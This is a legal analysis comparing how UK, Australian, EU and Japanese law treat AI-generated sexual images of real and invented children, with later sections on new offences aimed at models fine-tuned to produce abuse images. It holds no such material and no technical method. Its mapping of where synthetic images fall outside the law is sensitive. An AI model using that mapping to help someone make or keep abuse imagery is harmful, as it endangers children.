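The courts have interpreted "make" broadly. In *R v Bowden* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that downloading an image counts as making it, because it creates a new copy. A person who asks a model for an unlawful image and saves the result plainly makes one. In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the court added that the act must be deliberate, and that the person must know the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. A user who asked for something innocent and received an unlawful picture would therefore not be guilty of making it, but might commit an offence by keeping it.

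Possession is an offence under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, compared with ten for making or distributing. The accused has a defence if he proves that he had a legitimate reason for possessing the image, that he had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was, or that he received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

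Whether an image looks like a photograph is usually obvious, but the High Court had to consider the question in *Goodland v DPP* (2000), where the defendant had taped together parts of two photographs. The judges held that the result was not a pseudo-photograph, because anyone could see that it was two pictures taped together. An AI image with a badly drawn hand would probably still look like a photograph, but one in the style of a watercolour would not. Polished computer graphics are harder to classify, and the jury decides those cases.

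### Why a cartoon falls under a different offence

An image that does not look like a photograph may be a prohibited image under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. Before that offence existed, people in England could lawfully possess a sexual drawing of an imaginary child, although publishing one could break the older law on obscene publications. Section 62 made possession a crime if the image meets all of these conditions:

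- It is pornographic, meaning that it must reasonably be assumed that someone produced it solely or mainly for sexual arousal.
- It focuses solely or mainly on a child's genitals or anal region, or portrays one of a list of sexual acts.
- It is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character.

The Act states that a "child" can be imaginary, and it uses the same impression rule for age as the 1978 Act. It also excludes indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children from its definition of an image, so the same picture cannot fall under both regimes. The maximum sentence is three years.

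Two pictures of the same scene can therefore have different legal consequences. Suppose both show a child in a sexualised pose, with no sexual act and no focus on the genitals. If one looks like a photograph, a jury could find it indecent, and whoever made it could face up to ten years in prison. If the other is a drawing, it is not a prohibited image. Changing a picture's style can move it from one offence to the other, or out of the criminal law altogether.

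Section 62 does not apply in Scotland. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reflects this difference in its new offences concerning image-generating tools, which define an abuse image to include prohibited images in the rest of the UK but only photographs and pseudo-photographs in Scotland.

The 2026 Act also extends the offence of possessing a manual on sexually abusing children, which has existed since 2015 but did not cover guides on making pseudo-photographs. According to the government's factsheet, the amended offence covers advice on both pseudo-photographs and prohibited images.

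### Images of fictional adults, and adults who pretend to be children

British law also bans some pornography that shows only adults. Section 63 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes it an offence to possess an "extreme pornographic image". The image must be pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must portray a listed act, such as rape or an act that threatens a person's life. The portrayal must be explicit and realistic, and a reasonable person looking at it must think that the people are real. A photorealistic AI image of people who do not exist can meet this test, but a cartoon cannot.

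Sections 104 to 107 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* apply a similar test to more kinds of pornography. Sections 104 and 105 concern images of strangulation or suffocation, and section 105 applies to Scotland. Section 106 concerns images of penetrative sex between close relatives, and between step-relatives or foster relatives if at least one of them is, or pretends to be, under 18. Section 107 concerns images of sexual activity involving someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. Unlike the 2008 offence, none of these requires the image to be grossly offensive or obscene. As of 25 August 2026, none of the four sections was in force.

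| UK offence | Image covered | Maximum for possession | Maximum for making or publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 and 1988 Acts | Indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2009 Act, section 62 | Prohibited image of a child | 3 years | No separate offence |
| 2008 Act, section 63 | Extreme pornographic image | 2 or 3 years, depending on the act shown | No separate offence |
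| 2026 Act, sections 104 and 105 | Strangulation or suffocation | 2 years | 5 years for publishing |
| 2026 Act, section 106 | Sex between relatives | 2 years | 5 years for publishing |
| 2026 Act, section 107 | Sexual activity with a person under 16, real or pretended | 3 years | 5 years for publishing |

Under the 2026 Act, giving the image to one other person counts as publishing it. Making such an image is not a separate offence, but a user who makes one and saves it possesses it. Defences similar to those in the 1988 Act apply. People who took part in the act shown have a further defence if it involved no non-consensual harm and the other conditions for each offence are met. This defence cannot help someone who made the image with AI, because nobody took part. A couple may therefore be allowed to keep a recording of themselves, although a stranger who possessed a synthetic image of the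 same act would commit an offence.

Section 107 matters most for images that depict no real child, because the reasonable person considers both the picture's appearance and "any sound or information associated with the image", such as a title or caption. For the possession offence, the accused must also possess this information. A user's written request might count if it is stored with the picture. A photorealistic picture of a young adult could therefore be unlawful if the accompanying text gives her age as 15. The stated age does not count if it would be fanciful to believe it, as with a figure who is obviously middle-aged.

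Under sections 104 to 106, the reasonable person decides whether the people are real by looking at the image. Under section 107, the associated information is also relevant, so an accurate label saying that the picture is AI-generated might take it outside the offence. No court has yet had to decide this. The label makes no difference if the figure looks like a child, because the 1978 Act applies to an image that appears to be a photograph, whether or not anyone believes it is one.

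### Australia: any representation of a person

Australian federal law applies the same definition to photographs and drawings. Section 473.1 of the Criminal Code defines child abuse material to include material that depicts "a person, or a representation of a person," who is or appears to be under 18 and is or appears to be engaged in a sexual pose or sexual activity. It also covers material whose dominant characteristic is the depiction, for a sexual purpose, of such a person's sexual organs. In each case, the depiction must be one that reasonable people would regard as offensive in all the circumstances.

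To decide whether material is offensive, a court considers the standards of morality, decency and propriety that reasonable adults generally accept. It also considers any literary, artistic or educational merit, and whether the material is medical, legal or scientific in character. Merit is one factor among several, whereas in the United States serious artistic value prevents a work from being obscene.

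The leading case on cartoons is *McEwen v Simmons*, which the Supreme Court of New South Wales decided in December 2008. Alan McEwen had cartoons on his computer that showed figures based on the children in *The Simpsons* engaged in sexual acts. A magistrate convicted him of possessing child pornography under state law and of using the internet to access it under federal law, and fined him A$3,000. McEwen argued on appeal that the pictures did not depict a person because a cartoon character is not a person.

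Justice Adams dismissed the appeal. He held that "person" in both statutes included a fictional or imaginary character, and that departing from a realistic human form did not by itself stop a figure from being a person. In his view, the legislation was aimed both at the direct exploitation of children and at deterring the production of other material, including cartoons, that might fuel demand for material made by abusing children. The US Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument about markets six years earlier, but that case concerned whether a law was constitutional, while Adams had to decide only what Parliament had meant.

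Under the ruling, a figure could still be so crude or inhuman that it does not represent a person, and courts would have to judge this case by case. The statutes have changed since 2008, but the federal definition still includes a "representation of a person". An AI image of an invented child fits those words more easily than a yellow cartoon figure with four fingers does.

Australia's main federal offences depend on the use of a "carriage service", which in practice means a telephone network or the internet. Section 474.22 makes it an offence to use one to access, send, publish or ask for child abuse material. Section 474.22A covers possessing material obtained in this way, and section 474.23 covers producing, possessing or supplying material for use online. Each offence carries a maximum of 15 years in prison, even if the material is a cartoon or depicts no real person.

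Judges can take the difference between a real and a fictional child into account at sentencing. In *Minehan v R* (2010), the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal listed whether actual children were used to create the material among the factors that affect how serious an offence is. A fully synthetic image should therefore attract a lighter sentence than a record of abuse, all else being equal.

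Australia's federal offences may not cover a user who makes an image on a home computer with an open-weight model and never sends it to anyone. Section 474.22A presumes that a person used the internet to obtain the material, but the accused can try to prove otherwise. State law covers such cases. In New South Wales, producing or possessing child abuse material carries up to ten years in prison, even without any link to the internet. The state's definition includes a person who is merely "implied to be" a child.

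### The European Union's 2011 directive

An EU directive is an instruction to national legislatures. It sets minimum rules that member states must put into their own criminal law, and a user can be convicted only under the national law that results. Directive 2011/93 defines four categories of what it calls child pornography:

1. Material showing a child engaged in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct.
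2. Depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes.
3. Equivalent material showing any person who appears to be a child.
4. "Realistic images" of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct, or of a child's sexual organs, for primarily sexual purposes.

The last category is the one that covers fully synthetic images, although the wording could be clearer. A 2004 EU law referred to realistic images of "a non-existent child". The 2011 directive dropped "non-existent", so the category could be read as covering only realistic images of actual children. That reading is hard to reconcile with the special option the directive gives member states for realistic images made without using any real material. The option would have little purpose if the category did not include invented children.

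EU member states must set a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison for possession, two for distribution and three for production. Many go further. German law, for example, punishes distribution even if the image is obviously fictional, although it punishes possession only if the image shows an actual or realistic event.

Article 5(8) lets a member state choose not to punish someone for producing and possessing a realistic image if that person made it solely for private use, used no pornographic material showing a real child or a person appearing to be one, and created no risk that the image would spread. In a country that adopted this option, someone who made a fully synthetic image at home might be in a similar position to Anderegg on the possession charge, and better off in one respect, because the exemption also covers production.

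These conditions are hard to apply to generative models. Abuse images in the training data could defeat the exemption, as they could the American defence, and users generally cannot find out what a model was trained on. Using an online image service is also a problem, because the company may keep a copy that might spread. The exemption suits someone who uses an offline computer to run a model trained without abuse images. It never protects someone who downloads an image that another person made.

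A separate option, written for pornography with youthful performers, lets states exempt material in which the person who appears to be a child was in fact an adult. An invented person has no actual age, so the option does not obviously apply to a fully synthetic image.

### The recast directive agreed in June 2026

The Commission proposed a replacement, known as a recast, in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament then had to agree on a text. In an early draft, the Council of the EU (2024) extended "realistic images" to "realistic images, reproductions or representations" and promised in a footnote that the limits of this phrase would be explained. The Council settled its negotiating position that December, in *The draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*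 (2024).

The European Parliament (2025) wanted to address technology more fully. The amendments it adopted that June would cover representations "regardless of the method of their creation or manipulation", partly because of virtual-reality settings with avatars and simulated touch. According to the Parliament's summary, *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, its position also added the British term "pseudophotographs" to the definition.

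By March 2026, the negotiators had agreed in principle on several key definitions. An EU official told Agence Europe that deepfakes and AI-generated content should be covered by a specific offence (*Reform of CSAM directive takes shape at end of third interinstitutional negotiations*). They reached a provisional deal on 22 June, which the Parliament announced in *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). According to EUbusiness' *agreement on eu rules to combat child sexual abuse*, the new rules criminalise using technology to generate abuse images and videos, deepfakes and other material, and also cover AI systems for producing it. The deal raises maximum penalties for several offences and bans instruction manuals for abuse.

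The recast seems to clarify the law on photorealistic images of invented children more than it extends it, since the 2011 directive already covered realistic images. It makes a larger change for avatars and other representations that are not pictures in the usual sense. Both institutions' drafts put the word "realistic" before the whole list, so it presumably applies to every item. If the final text keeps that structure, states will remain free to allow or ban cartoons. It is unclear whether they will also keep the option on private use, which would matter far more to a person who makes images at home than any change to the definition.

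The directive was apparently still awaiting formal adoption in late November 2026. After the June deal, ECPAT, a network of child-protection groups, noted in *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead* that technical work on the text would continue for months. BILL's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, an automated legislative tracker, dates the responsible parliamentary committee's approval of the deal to 4 November and lists adoption by the full Parliament and the Council as pending. The Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026), updated on 27 November, mentions no vote on it among the main business of that month's second session.

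National governments will have three years to change their laws, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse*. Even with prompt adoption, the deadline would fall no earlier than the end of 2029. Until then, the 2011 directive and the national laws based on it determine a user's legal risk.

### Three images under the three definitions

To compare the legal systems, suppose a user in each has used AI to make three sexually explicit images, none of which depicts a real person, and has kept them.

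| Image | United Kingdom | Australia | EU minimum under the 2011 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic image of a child | Unlawful pseudo-photograph | Unlawful | Unlawful, unless the state exempts private use |
| Obvious drawing of a child | Unlawful prohibited image, except in Scotland | Unlawful if reasonable people would find it offensive | No ban required |
| Photorealistic figure who looks adult, with text giving an age of 15 | Probably lawful until section 107 is in force | Probably unlawful | Probably no ban required |

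The last image is the hardest because the picture and the text conflict. Under the 1978 Act, the pseudo-photograph itself must give the impression of a child, and a figure who looks adult does not give that impression. Section 107 would reverse the result if a reasonable person found the stated age believable and thought the figure was real. But a stated age of 17 would fall outside section 107, even though the 1978 Act protects everyone under 18.

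In Australia, the answer depends on the text accompanying the image. The Criminal Code covers material that describes a person who is "implied to be" under 18, and "material" can combine several forms of communication. A court could therefore treat the picture and its caption as one item, or treat the caption as unlawful on its own if it describes sexual activity. New South Wales law leads to the same result more directly because its definition applies "implied" to depictions as well as descriptions.

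EU law is the least certain here. The 2011 directive refers to material that "visually depicts" a person appearing to be a child, which suggests that a caption cannot make an adult-looking figure count as a child. But the category of realistic images refers simply to "a child", and a prosecutor might argue that a fictional person is whatever age their creator gives them. Judging age by appearance seems the better reading, since the directive does not cover purely written material.

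### The free-expression objection and the reply

Critics of the appearance test object that it punishes private fantasy and makes the offence depend on how a stranger would judge a fictional character's age. That judgement is especially uncertain for stylised drawings, in which adult characters often have large eyes and small bodies. An artist or reader may not know that a picture is illegal until a court rules on it.

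In Europe, the free-expression objection has legal force but seldom succeeds. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects even expression that shocks or offends, but it allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society for aims such as protecting morals or the rights of others. British and EU legislators can therefore openly justify a restriction on moral grounds, and courts give national authorities wide discretion. Australia has no national bill of rights, and the freedom its High Court has found in the constitution protects only political communication.

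The objection did succeed in Sweden. In 2012, the Swedish Supreme Court acquitted Simon Lundström, a translator of Japanese comics, who had 39 drawings on his computer that lower courts had found to be child pornography. The judges agreed that the drawings were pornographic and showed children, but found that only one could possibly be mistaken for an image of a real child, and that his work gave him good reason to possess it. They held that punishing him for the rest would restrict freedom of expression and information more than the law's purpose required. The decision is consistent with the EU directive, which covers only realistic images.

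Legislators reply that photorealistic images endanger real children even when they depict no real child. The British government's factsheet cites grooming, blackmail, the normalisation of abuse and the burden on investigators. Of these arguments, the burden on investigators is the most specific to photorealistic images that show no real person.

The Parliament adopted its position in June 2025 by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions. In its report of the vote, *Fight against child sexual abuse*, Jeroen Lenaers, who led the Parliament's work on the directive, summarised the legislators' position: "lifelike AI material will be treated the same as real material". The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on criminal law rules* (2026) cites the spread of AI-generated material as a reason for urgency and notes that reports of online child sexual abuse rose from one million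 in 2010 to more than 23 million in 2025. Those reports cover abuse of every kind, so they are weak evidence about synthetic images. The IWF argues that the recast directive will close gaps that offenders exploit because national laws differ.

The enforcement argument that the US Supreme Court rejected in 2002 depends less on disputed research. The argument is that if prosecutors had to prove that the child existed, people with real abuse images could claim that AI had made them. A narrower law could address this by making the accused prove that an image is synthetic, as the American "indistinguishable" provision does, but some people whose images involved no real child would lack the evidence to prove it.

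None of this justifies banning cartoons, which create no doubt about whether a child needs help. When the British government consulted on the prohibited-image offence in 2007, it acknowledged it knew of no specific research linking such images to offences against children. It relied instead on the view of police and child-welfare groups that the images reinforce inappropriate attitudes towards children. Parliament was entitled to act on that view, but anyone who rejects it has been given no other strong reason to accept a prison sentence for possessing a drawing.

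## Japan: a child pornography law limited to real children

Japan gives users more freedom than the other four systems to make and keep sexual images of a fictional child. Its child pornography law covers only images of real children, so it excludes images of invented ones, even those indistinguishable from photographs. Publishing or selling such images can still be illegal, because a much older obscenity law applies to images of anyone, real or imaginary.

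### The 1999 Act and the possession ban of 2014

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on child prostitution and child pornography in 1999, defining a child as a person under 18. Child pornography means photographs, electronic records or other media that visibly depict a child in sexual intercourse or a similar act, in sexual touching, or wholly or partly naked. For the last two categories, the image must also be sexually arousing. Unlike Australian law, the definition does not mention people who merely appear to be children, or "representations" of a person.

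At first, people could lawfully keep such material if they did not intend to pass it on. The Diet amended the law in June 2014 because, according to Amada's *Criminal Regulations Regarding Child Pornography in Japan* (2016), lawmakers no longer thought it enough to pursue suppliers and wanted to punish consumers too. Since July 2015, possession has carried up to one year in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million, but only if the person obtained the material voluntarily and keeps it to satisfy their sexual curiosity. The amendment also narrowed the category of nudity, which now covers only images that expose or emphasise the child's sexual body parts.

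The Diet argued most fiercely over manga, anime and computer graphics. A 2013 version of the bill would have left them lawful but required the government to study whether they were connected with offences against children. Manga artists and publishers saw the study as the first step towards a ban, and the final bill omitted it. Taipei Times (2014) reported that the new law excluded drawings and computer-generated images after calls to protect free expression.

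Article 21 of Japan's constitution guarantees freedom of expression, but the exclusion also follows from the Act's purpose of protecting children's rights. Amada frames the issue as whether creative works made without real children meaningfully infringe those rights. Artists also had a practical concern, because a drawn character's age can't be verified. In 2010, the Tokyo assembly rejected a proposal to restrict sales to minors of works about sexualised "non-existent youths", meaning characters who seemed to be under 18, after artists complained that nobody could apply the term predictably. It later passed a revised version without the term.

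### The 2020 decision on computer graphics

Excluding computer graphics left open whether the law covers those made from photographs of a real child. That question reached the Supreme Court in the case of a graphic designer from Gifu. According to The Japan Times (2016), he created images of nude girls in 2009 and later sold them online to three people for ¥4,410 in total. The Tokyo District Court considered 34 images and, as Amada notes, found that only three were child pornography. It gave the designer a suspended one-year prison sentence and a fine of ¥300,000. The Tokyo High Court kept only the fine.

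The Supreme Court of Japan dismissed his final appeal in January 2020 (*2017 (A) 242*). It held that child pornography means media depicting a real child and "does not include" media depicting a child who is not real. The court was interpreting the Act as it stood before the 2014 amendment, but the amendment did not change the relevant wording.

The three images still met the test. The designer had made them using three photographs from books first published between 1982 and 1984. The photographs showed a real person under 18 naked, and the judges found that his graphics depicted that child. They did not suggest that using photographs of a real child would be enough on its own, and they set no test for how closely an image must resemble the child.

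The defence also argued that the person had to be under 18 when the designer made the graphics. By 2009, the girl in the photographs would have been an adult for years. The judges rejected this argument. In a concurring opinion, Justice Atsushi Yamaguchi wrote that the offence protects a child's interest in not becoming a target of sexual exploitation, and that this interest deserves the same protection after the child turns 18. His reasoning also explains why the Act does not cover invented children, since they have no such interest to protect.

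The decision clearly covers a person who uses an AI image editor to produce a recognisable version of a photograph of a naked child. It probably does not cover the ordinary output of a model trained on many photographs, even abuse photographs, because the output does not usually depict any of the people in them. Under American and EU law, abuse images in the training data might deprive the user of a defence or an exemption. In Japan, they would apparently not affect the user's liability unless the model reproduced a particular child. In April 2025, The Japan Times described AI images as a legal grey zone in which people whose photographs had been used as training data had no clear path to justice.

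### The Nagoya judgment of June 2026

A court first applied the Act to possession of AI-generated images in a case about real pupils. Shota Suito, a former primary school teacher in Nagoya, belonged to a group of seven teachers suspected of sharing secretly filmed images of girls. The Star's *Ex-teacher indicted for possessing deepfake child pornography in Japan* (2025), a Yomiuri Shimbun report, says that he sent another person pictures of two children that were stored at his school, and had that person use generative AI to turn them into nude images. Prosecutors charged him with possessing the two resulting images at his home in March 2025.

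The Nagoya District Court convicted the teacher on 4 June 2026. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Court Recognizes AI-Created Naked Girl Images as Child Porn*, Judge Takaaki Matsumoto found that the images came from an AI image-editing website and were based on photographs of students. Without that link to real children, the possession charge would have failed under the Supreme Court's reading of the Act. From the start, the police had treated the images as child pornography because the faces identified the children, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Sexual deepfakes face first crackdown; Nagoya teacher referred to prosecutors, Indicted* (2025).

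Suito received three and a half years in prison. Possession carries at most one year, so most of the sentence must relate to his other offences, and its length is weak evidence of how seriously the court took the AI images. The Nagoya Summary Court imposed a ¥500,000 fine on a man in his thirties who supplied sexual deepfakes to the group, according to Chunichi Shimbun's *盗撮教員グループに性的ディープフェイク提供、30代男性に罰金50万円 名古屋簡裁*.

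The judgment goes further than the 2020 decision in one respect. The designer in the earlier case had copied photographs of a real naked child, whereas in Nagoya the software added the nudity and only the rest of the picture came from the pupils. Yamaguchi's reasoning supports this extension, because a girl whose classmates or teachers can recognise her in a fake nude has become a target of sexual exploitation even if the body is not hers. But other courts do not have to follow a district court, and harder cases could arise, such as a face blended from several pupils or a real child's body with an invented face.

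Masaki Ueda, an expert on obscenity regulation at Kanagawa University, told the Yomiuri that treating such images as child pornography challenges the premise of the Act, though he thought it would help prevent the misuse of children's pictures. He also thought it risked blurring the line between creative works and child pornography, and suggested limiting the law to generated images in which the face is identical to the one in the original. That would protect artists who use photographs for reference, but it might also let an offender escape liability by altering the face slightly. A test of whether acquaintances would recognise the child seems better suited to the harm.

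### Article 175 and images of nobody

Article 175 of the Penal Code punishes people who distribute or publicly display obscene material, including electronic files, or who keep it in order to sell it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine of ¥2.5 million, or both. The prosecutor need not show that the image depicts a real person, and the offence is the same whether the figure is a child or an adult.

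The courts still use a definition of obscenity from 1957, when the Supreme Court upheld convictions over a translation of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Material is obscene if it needlessly arouses sexual desire, offends an ordinary person's sense of sexual shame and violates proper ideas of sexual morality. The law protects public morals and has never required harm to the person shown. It also applies to drawings. In 2007, the Supreme Court let stand a publisher's conviction over an explicit manga. Police and publishers pay most attention to whether genitals are visible, so Japanese pornography usually hides them behind a mosaic.

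AI entered this area of law with a case about mosaics. SoraNews24 (2022) describes a man who used machine learning to cover the mosaics in commercial videos with simulated genitals and then sold the results. The Kyoto District Court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for copyright violation and displaying obscene electronic material. The performers were real adults, but the software generated the genitals that made the videos obscene.

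In April 2025, police arrested four people on suspicion of selling obscene AI-generated posters online (The Yomiuri Shimbun, *生成AI作成のわいせつポスターをネットで販売か、男女4人を逮捕…「手軽に稼げコスパよかった」*, 2025). The women on the posters reportedly did not exist, but Article 175 applies whether or not an image depicts a real person. That October, Tokyo police used the same article against a man accused of publishing sexual deepfakes of female celebrities, although it creates an offence against public morals rather than against the people depicted.

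Together, the two laws produce the following position for an image that shows a child and meets the relevant definition:

| What the user does | Fully synthetic image | Deepfake of a real child |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it privately | Lawful | Up to 1 year, if kept to satisfy sexual curiosity |
| Sends it to one acquaintance | Probably lawful | Up to 3 years |
| Sells it or posts it publicly | Up to 2 years if obscene | Up to 5 years |

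Making a fully synthetic image for oneself is also lawful, however realistic it is. A user in Japan could therefore keep all three images compared in the previous section. Sending one to a single acquaintance is probably lawful because "distribution" under Article 175 means supplying an image to an unspecified person or a large number of people. Buying an obscene image is not an offence under the article either.

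Because private use is lawful, the model's developer cannot be an accomplice to it. If the user then sells obscene images, the developer's liability depends largely on the Supreme Court's 2011 ruling on the file-sharing program Winny.

### The argument over reform

Katsuhiko Takeda, who runs the charity ChildFund Japan, argues in Nippon Research Center's *ディープフェイクポルノから子どもを守る！* (2025) that a law limited to real children is no longer adequate, because anyone can now generate a picture that looks just like a real child and viewers cannot tell whether the person exists. He adds that many countries ban all such material whether or not the child is real. That is accurate for Britain and Australia but too broad for the United States and the EU. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child has also urged Japan to cover images of people who appear to be children.

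Takeda's strongest point is that proof is difficult, because a person with genuine abuse photographs could claim that AI made them. Proof was difficult before AI too. In the designer's case, the court accepted only three of the 34 images.

Public opinion seems to favour reform. ChildFund commissioned a survey of 1,200 people aged 15 to 79 in early 2026, published as *生成AI（人工知能）と子どもの人権侵害についての国民意識調査* (2026). In it, 59.3% said the law should ban all sexual content involving children, whether or not the child exists. Another 18.6% would extend the ban only to altered or composite images of real children, and 10.3% would keep the law as they understood it. Women were more likely than men to want a complete ban (66.8% against 51.6%). But the question did not separate photorealistic images from manga, and it came after several others about deepfakes, so the result is weak evidence that most Japanese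 people want to outlaw drawings.

ChildFund Japan's legal proposal is narrower than what the majority chose. It asks for a new standard for when an image depicts a real child, which might include images that depict only part of a child's face or body. This would resolve some of the doubts left by the Nagoya judgment but leave fully synthetic images lawful.

Opponents of a wider ban include manga artists, publishers and free-expression groups. They argue that a drawing has no victim, that Article 175 already restricts obscene works, and that a character's age can only be guessed. Artists also fear that publishers and online shops would drop lawful works to avoid legal risk. Takeda acknowledges that people who want the world of fantasy respected have held reform back by appealing to free expression.

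These objections are much stronger for manga than for photorealistic images. A ban modelled on the EU's "realistic images" would leave nearly all manga and anime unaffected. But it would give the Act a new purpose, because the ban could not be justified as protecting the child in the picture. Legislators would have to cite grooming, the burden on investigators or public morality instead, and artists could reasonably ask why those reasons applied only to photorealistic images.

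Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026) gives police figures of 123 cases for January to June 2026, compared with 114 in all of 2025. Every case had an identifiable victim, most often a junior high school student. The rise is a reason to enforce and clarify the law on deepfakes, but the figures provide no evidence about images of invented children.

### What the government has proposed

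The government has so far preferred to rely on existing law. In May 2025, while the upper house was considering the new AI bill, Toshiko Takeya of the ruling coalition asked whether it would stop people from possessing AI-made child pornography. The minister, Minoru Kiuchi, answered that existing statutes would apply and that, where they fell short, the government could investigate and offer guidance, according to *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか* on 国会まるごとナビ, an online guide to Diet debates. The committees that examined the bill in each house attached resolutions calling for strict enforcement against deepfake pornography, especially when it uses children's images, and for a study of further measures. A government timetable from that September, *「課題と論点の整理」に基づく工程表* (2025), schedules surveys and reviews into 2027.

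The government appears to have proposed no bill to amend the 1999 Act in the second half of 2026. A government panel did outline amendments to the AI law on 27 November, which would add penalties and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji Press' report on the amendments, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), mentions no provision on sexual images.

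The Children and Families Agency is working on rules for social media. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Penalties for Social Media over Child Safety* (2026) reports that in July the agency's advisers raised the possibility of penalties for operators that do too little to keep children safe. The government aims to submit that legislation in 2027, and in November the agency also proposed a council to study how generative AI and other technologies affect children, according to News On Japan's *Japan to Establish Panel to Examine Impact of Internet Use on Children*. As reported, none of these plans would change which images a person may make or keep.

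## Offences aimed at AI models built to produce abuse images

A person who trains a model to produce abuse images may possess no such images. The model file contains numbers rather than images, so laws on making and possessing images do not normally apply to it. Legislators have started to close this gap with offences covering models or add-ons made or adapted to produce unlawful images. The UK has enacted such an offence, the EU has agreed on one, and an Australian member of parliament has proposed one. Each offence has to distinguish a model's purpose from its capability, because many lawful models can also produce unlawful images.

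### Why legislators turned to the tool

According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train off-the-shelf models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, then sell the retrained models to other offenders at a significant profit. Before the Act, UK law banned the images but not the models, so to convict a seller who kept no images, prosecutors had to connect him to a crime that a buyer committed or was meant to commit.

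A ban on the tool also lets the police act earlier. If they seize only a collection of images, the model can keep producing new ones.

The factsheet also mentions that the IWF found a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Those victims have a strong complaint even before anyone uses the models, but that complaint doesn't apply to a generator that depicts only invented children. The case for banning such a generator depends on the case for banning its images, so someone who thinks people should be free to make the images at home has little reason to punish them for having the software.

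The offence also punishes preparation, possibly before anyone has made an image. Critics can object to this, but legislators have long accepted such offences. British law punishes people who make or supply articles for use in fraud, and a 2013 EU directive on cyberattacks covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing them. Those laws raised the same dual-use problem, since security testers and criminals often use the same programs.

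### The British offence, element by element

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland will have equivalent offences. Under section 46A, it is a crime to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" abuse images, or for helping someone to create them. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing.

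"Make" covers building a generator from scratch, and "adapt" covers fine-tuning an existing model. Most purpose-built generators are probably adaptations, because training an image model from scratch is expensive.

The key words of the offence, "for use for creating", seem to refer to the purpose for which someone made or adapted the thing. For possession and supply, this need not be the defendant's own purpose, so a person who keeps a purpose-built generator can be guilty even without planning to use it. Merely having an ordinary model is not this offence, even if the person plans to misuse it, but making an unlawful image is a separate offence.

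The law is less clear about what a prosecutor must prove about the state of mind of someone accused of making or adapting a generator. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person who makes an article for fraud must know that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intend someone to use it that way. Section 46A contains no such words. But British courts presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly excluded it, as the House of Lords confirmed in *B v DPP* (2000). The words "for use" also most naturally describe an aim. A court will probably require proof that the maker aimed to produce abuse images, but no court has yet decided the point.

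In England and Wales, the legal definition of abuse images includes prohibited images, so an AI model built to generate sexual cartoons of invented children can be illegal. To convict its maker, a jury might have to decide whether images the model has not yet produced would be pornographic and grossly offensive. Sample outputs would make that decision much easier.

A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. This covers a complete model, an add-on file or a website that generates images on request. It may also cover a collection of pictures assembled to train a generator, because the collection is electronic information and helps to create abuse images. The definition is not limited to AI, and would also seem to cover a hidden camera adapted for taking indecent photographs of children.

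A supplier can commit the offence without charging money. The prohibited acts do not include using someone else's online generator, and a user probably does not possess software that stays on another company's server. But any image the user obtains from the generator falls under the ordinary image offences.

People accused of possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. They must prove both, so someone who ignored an obviously suggestive file name could be convicted even if he never gave it any thought. A further defence protects a person who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. (Separate provisions protect certain officials and internet services.)

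The defence of not knowing does not cover making or adapting a model, which is usually reasonable because people generally know what they are building. But a freelance engineer who trained an add-on for a client without looking at the client's pictures would have to persuade the court that he did not adapt the model "for use for" creating abuse images, because the only purpose he knew of was innocent.

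### Sentences, directors and commencement

The maximum sentence for the tool offence is five years in prison, which is half the maximum for making a single photorealistic image but higher than the maximum for possessing an unlawful drawing. A person sentenced to at least 12 months must also register with the police as a sex offender.

A company can commit the offence, and section 46C extends liability to a director, manager, secretary or similar officer who consented to it or connived in it. Consent means knowing the relevant facts and agreeing to what the company was doing. Connivance means, roughly, seeing what was happening and letting it continue. Section 46C does not cover neglect, as many British regulatory statutes do, so a director who carelessly failed to ask what the engineers were building should not be liable. An engineer who personally adapts the model can be guilty without being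 a director, because section 46A applies to any person.

The rule on officers also covers partnerships and unincorporated associations. An organised group of hobbyists might count as an association, and members who help manage it could then be liable for a generator the group produced.

The offence applies to acts abroad by UK nationals and companies formed under UK law, so a British company could not avoid it by training a model in another country. A foreign company that made a generator overseas would not be guilty of making it, but might still commit the supply offence by providing it to people in England.

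Section 72 had not come into force by August 2026, and it is unclear whether ministers have brought it into force since. Nobody can be prosecuted under it for making a generator before its start date, but anyone who still has the generator on that date can be prosecuted for possessing it.

### The EU offence

The recast EU directive still awaited formal adoption in late November 2026. It will require member states to punish people who design or adapt AI systems to produce abuse material, or who distribute such systems, according to the Council's summary of the June agreement, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*. The Star's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026) reports that the offence also covers acquiring and possessing these systems, with a sentence of up to two years. EU directives normally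 set a minimum for the maximum sentence in national law, so member states will probably be able to set a higher one.

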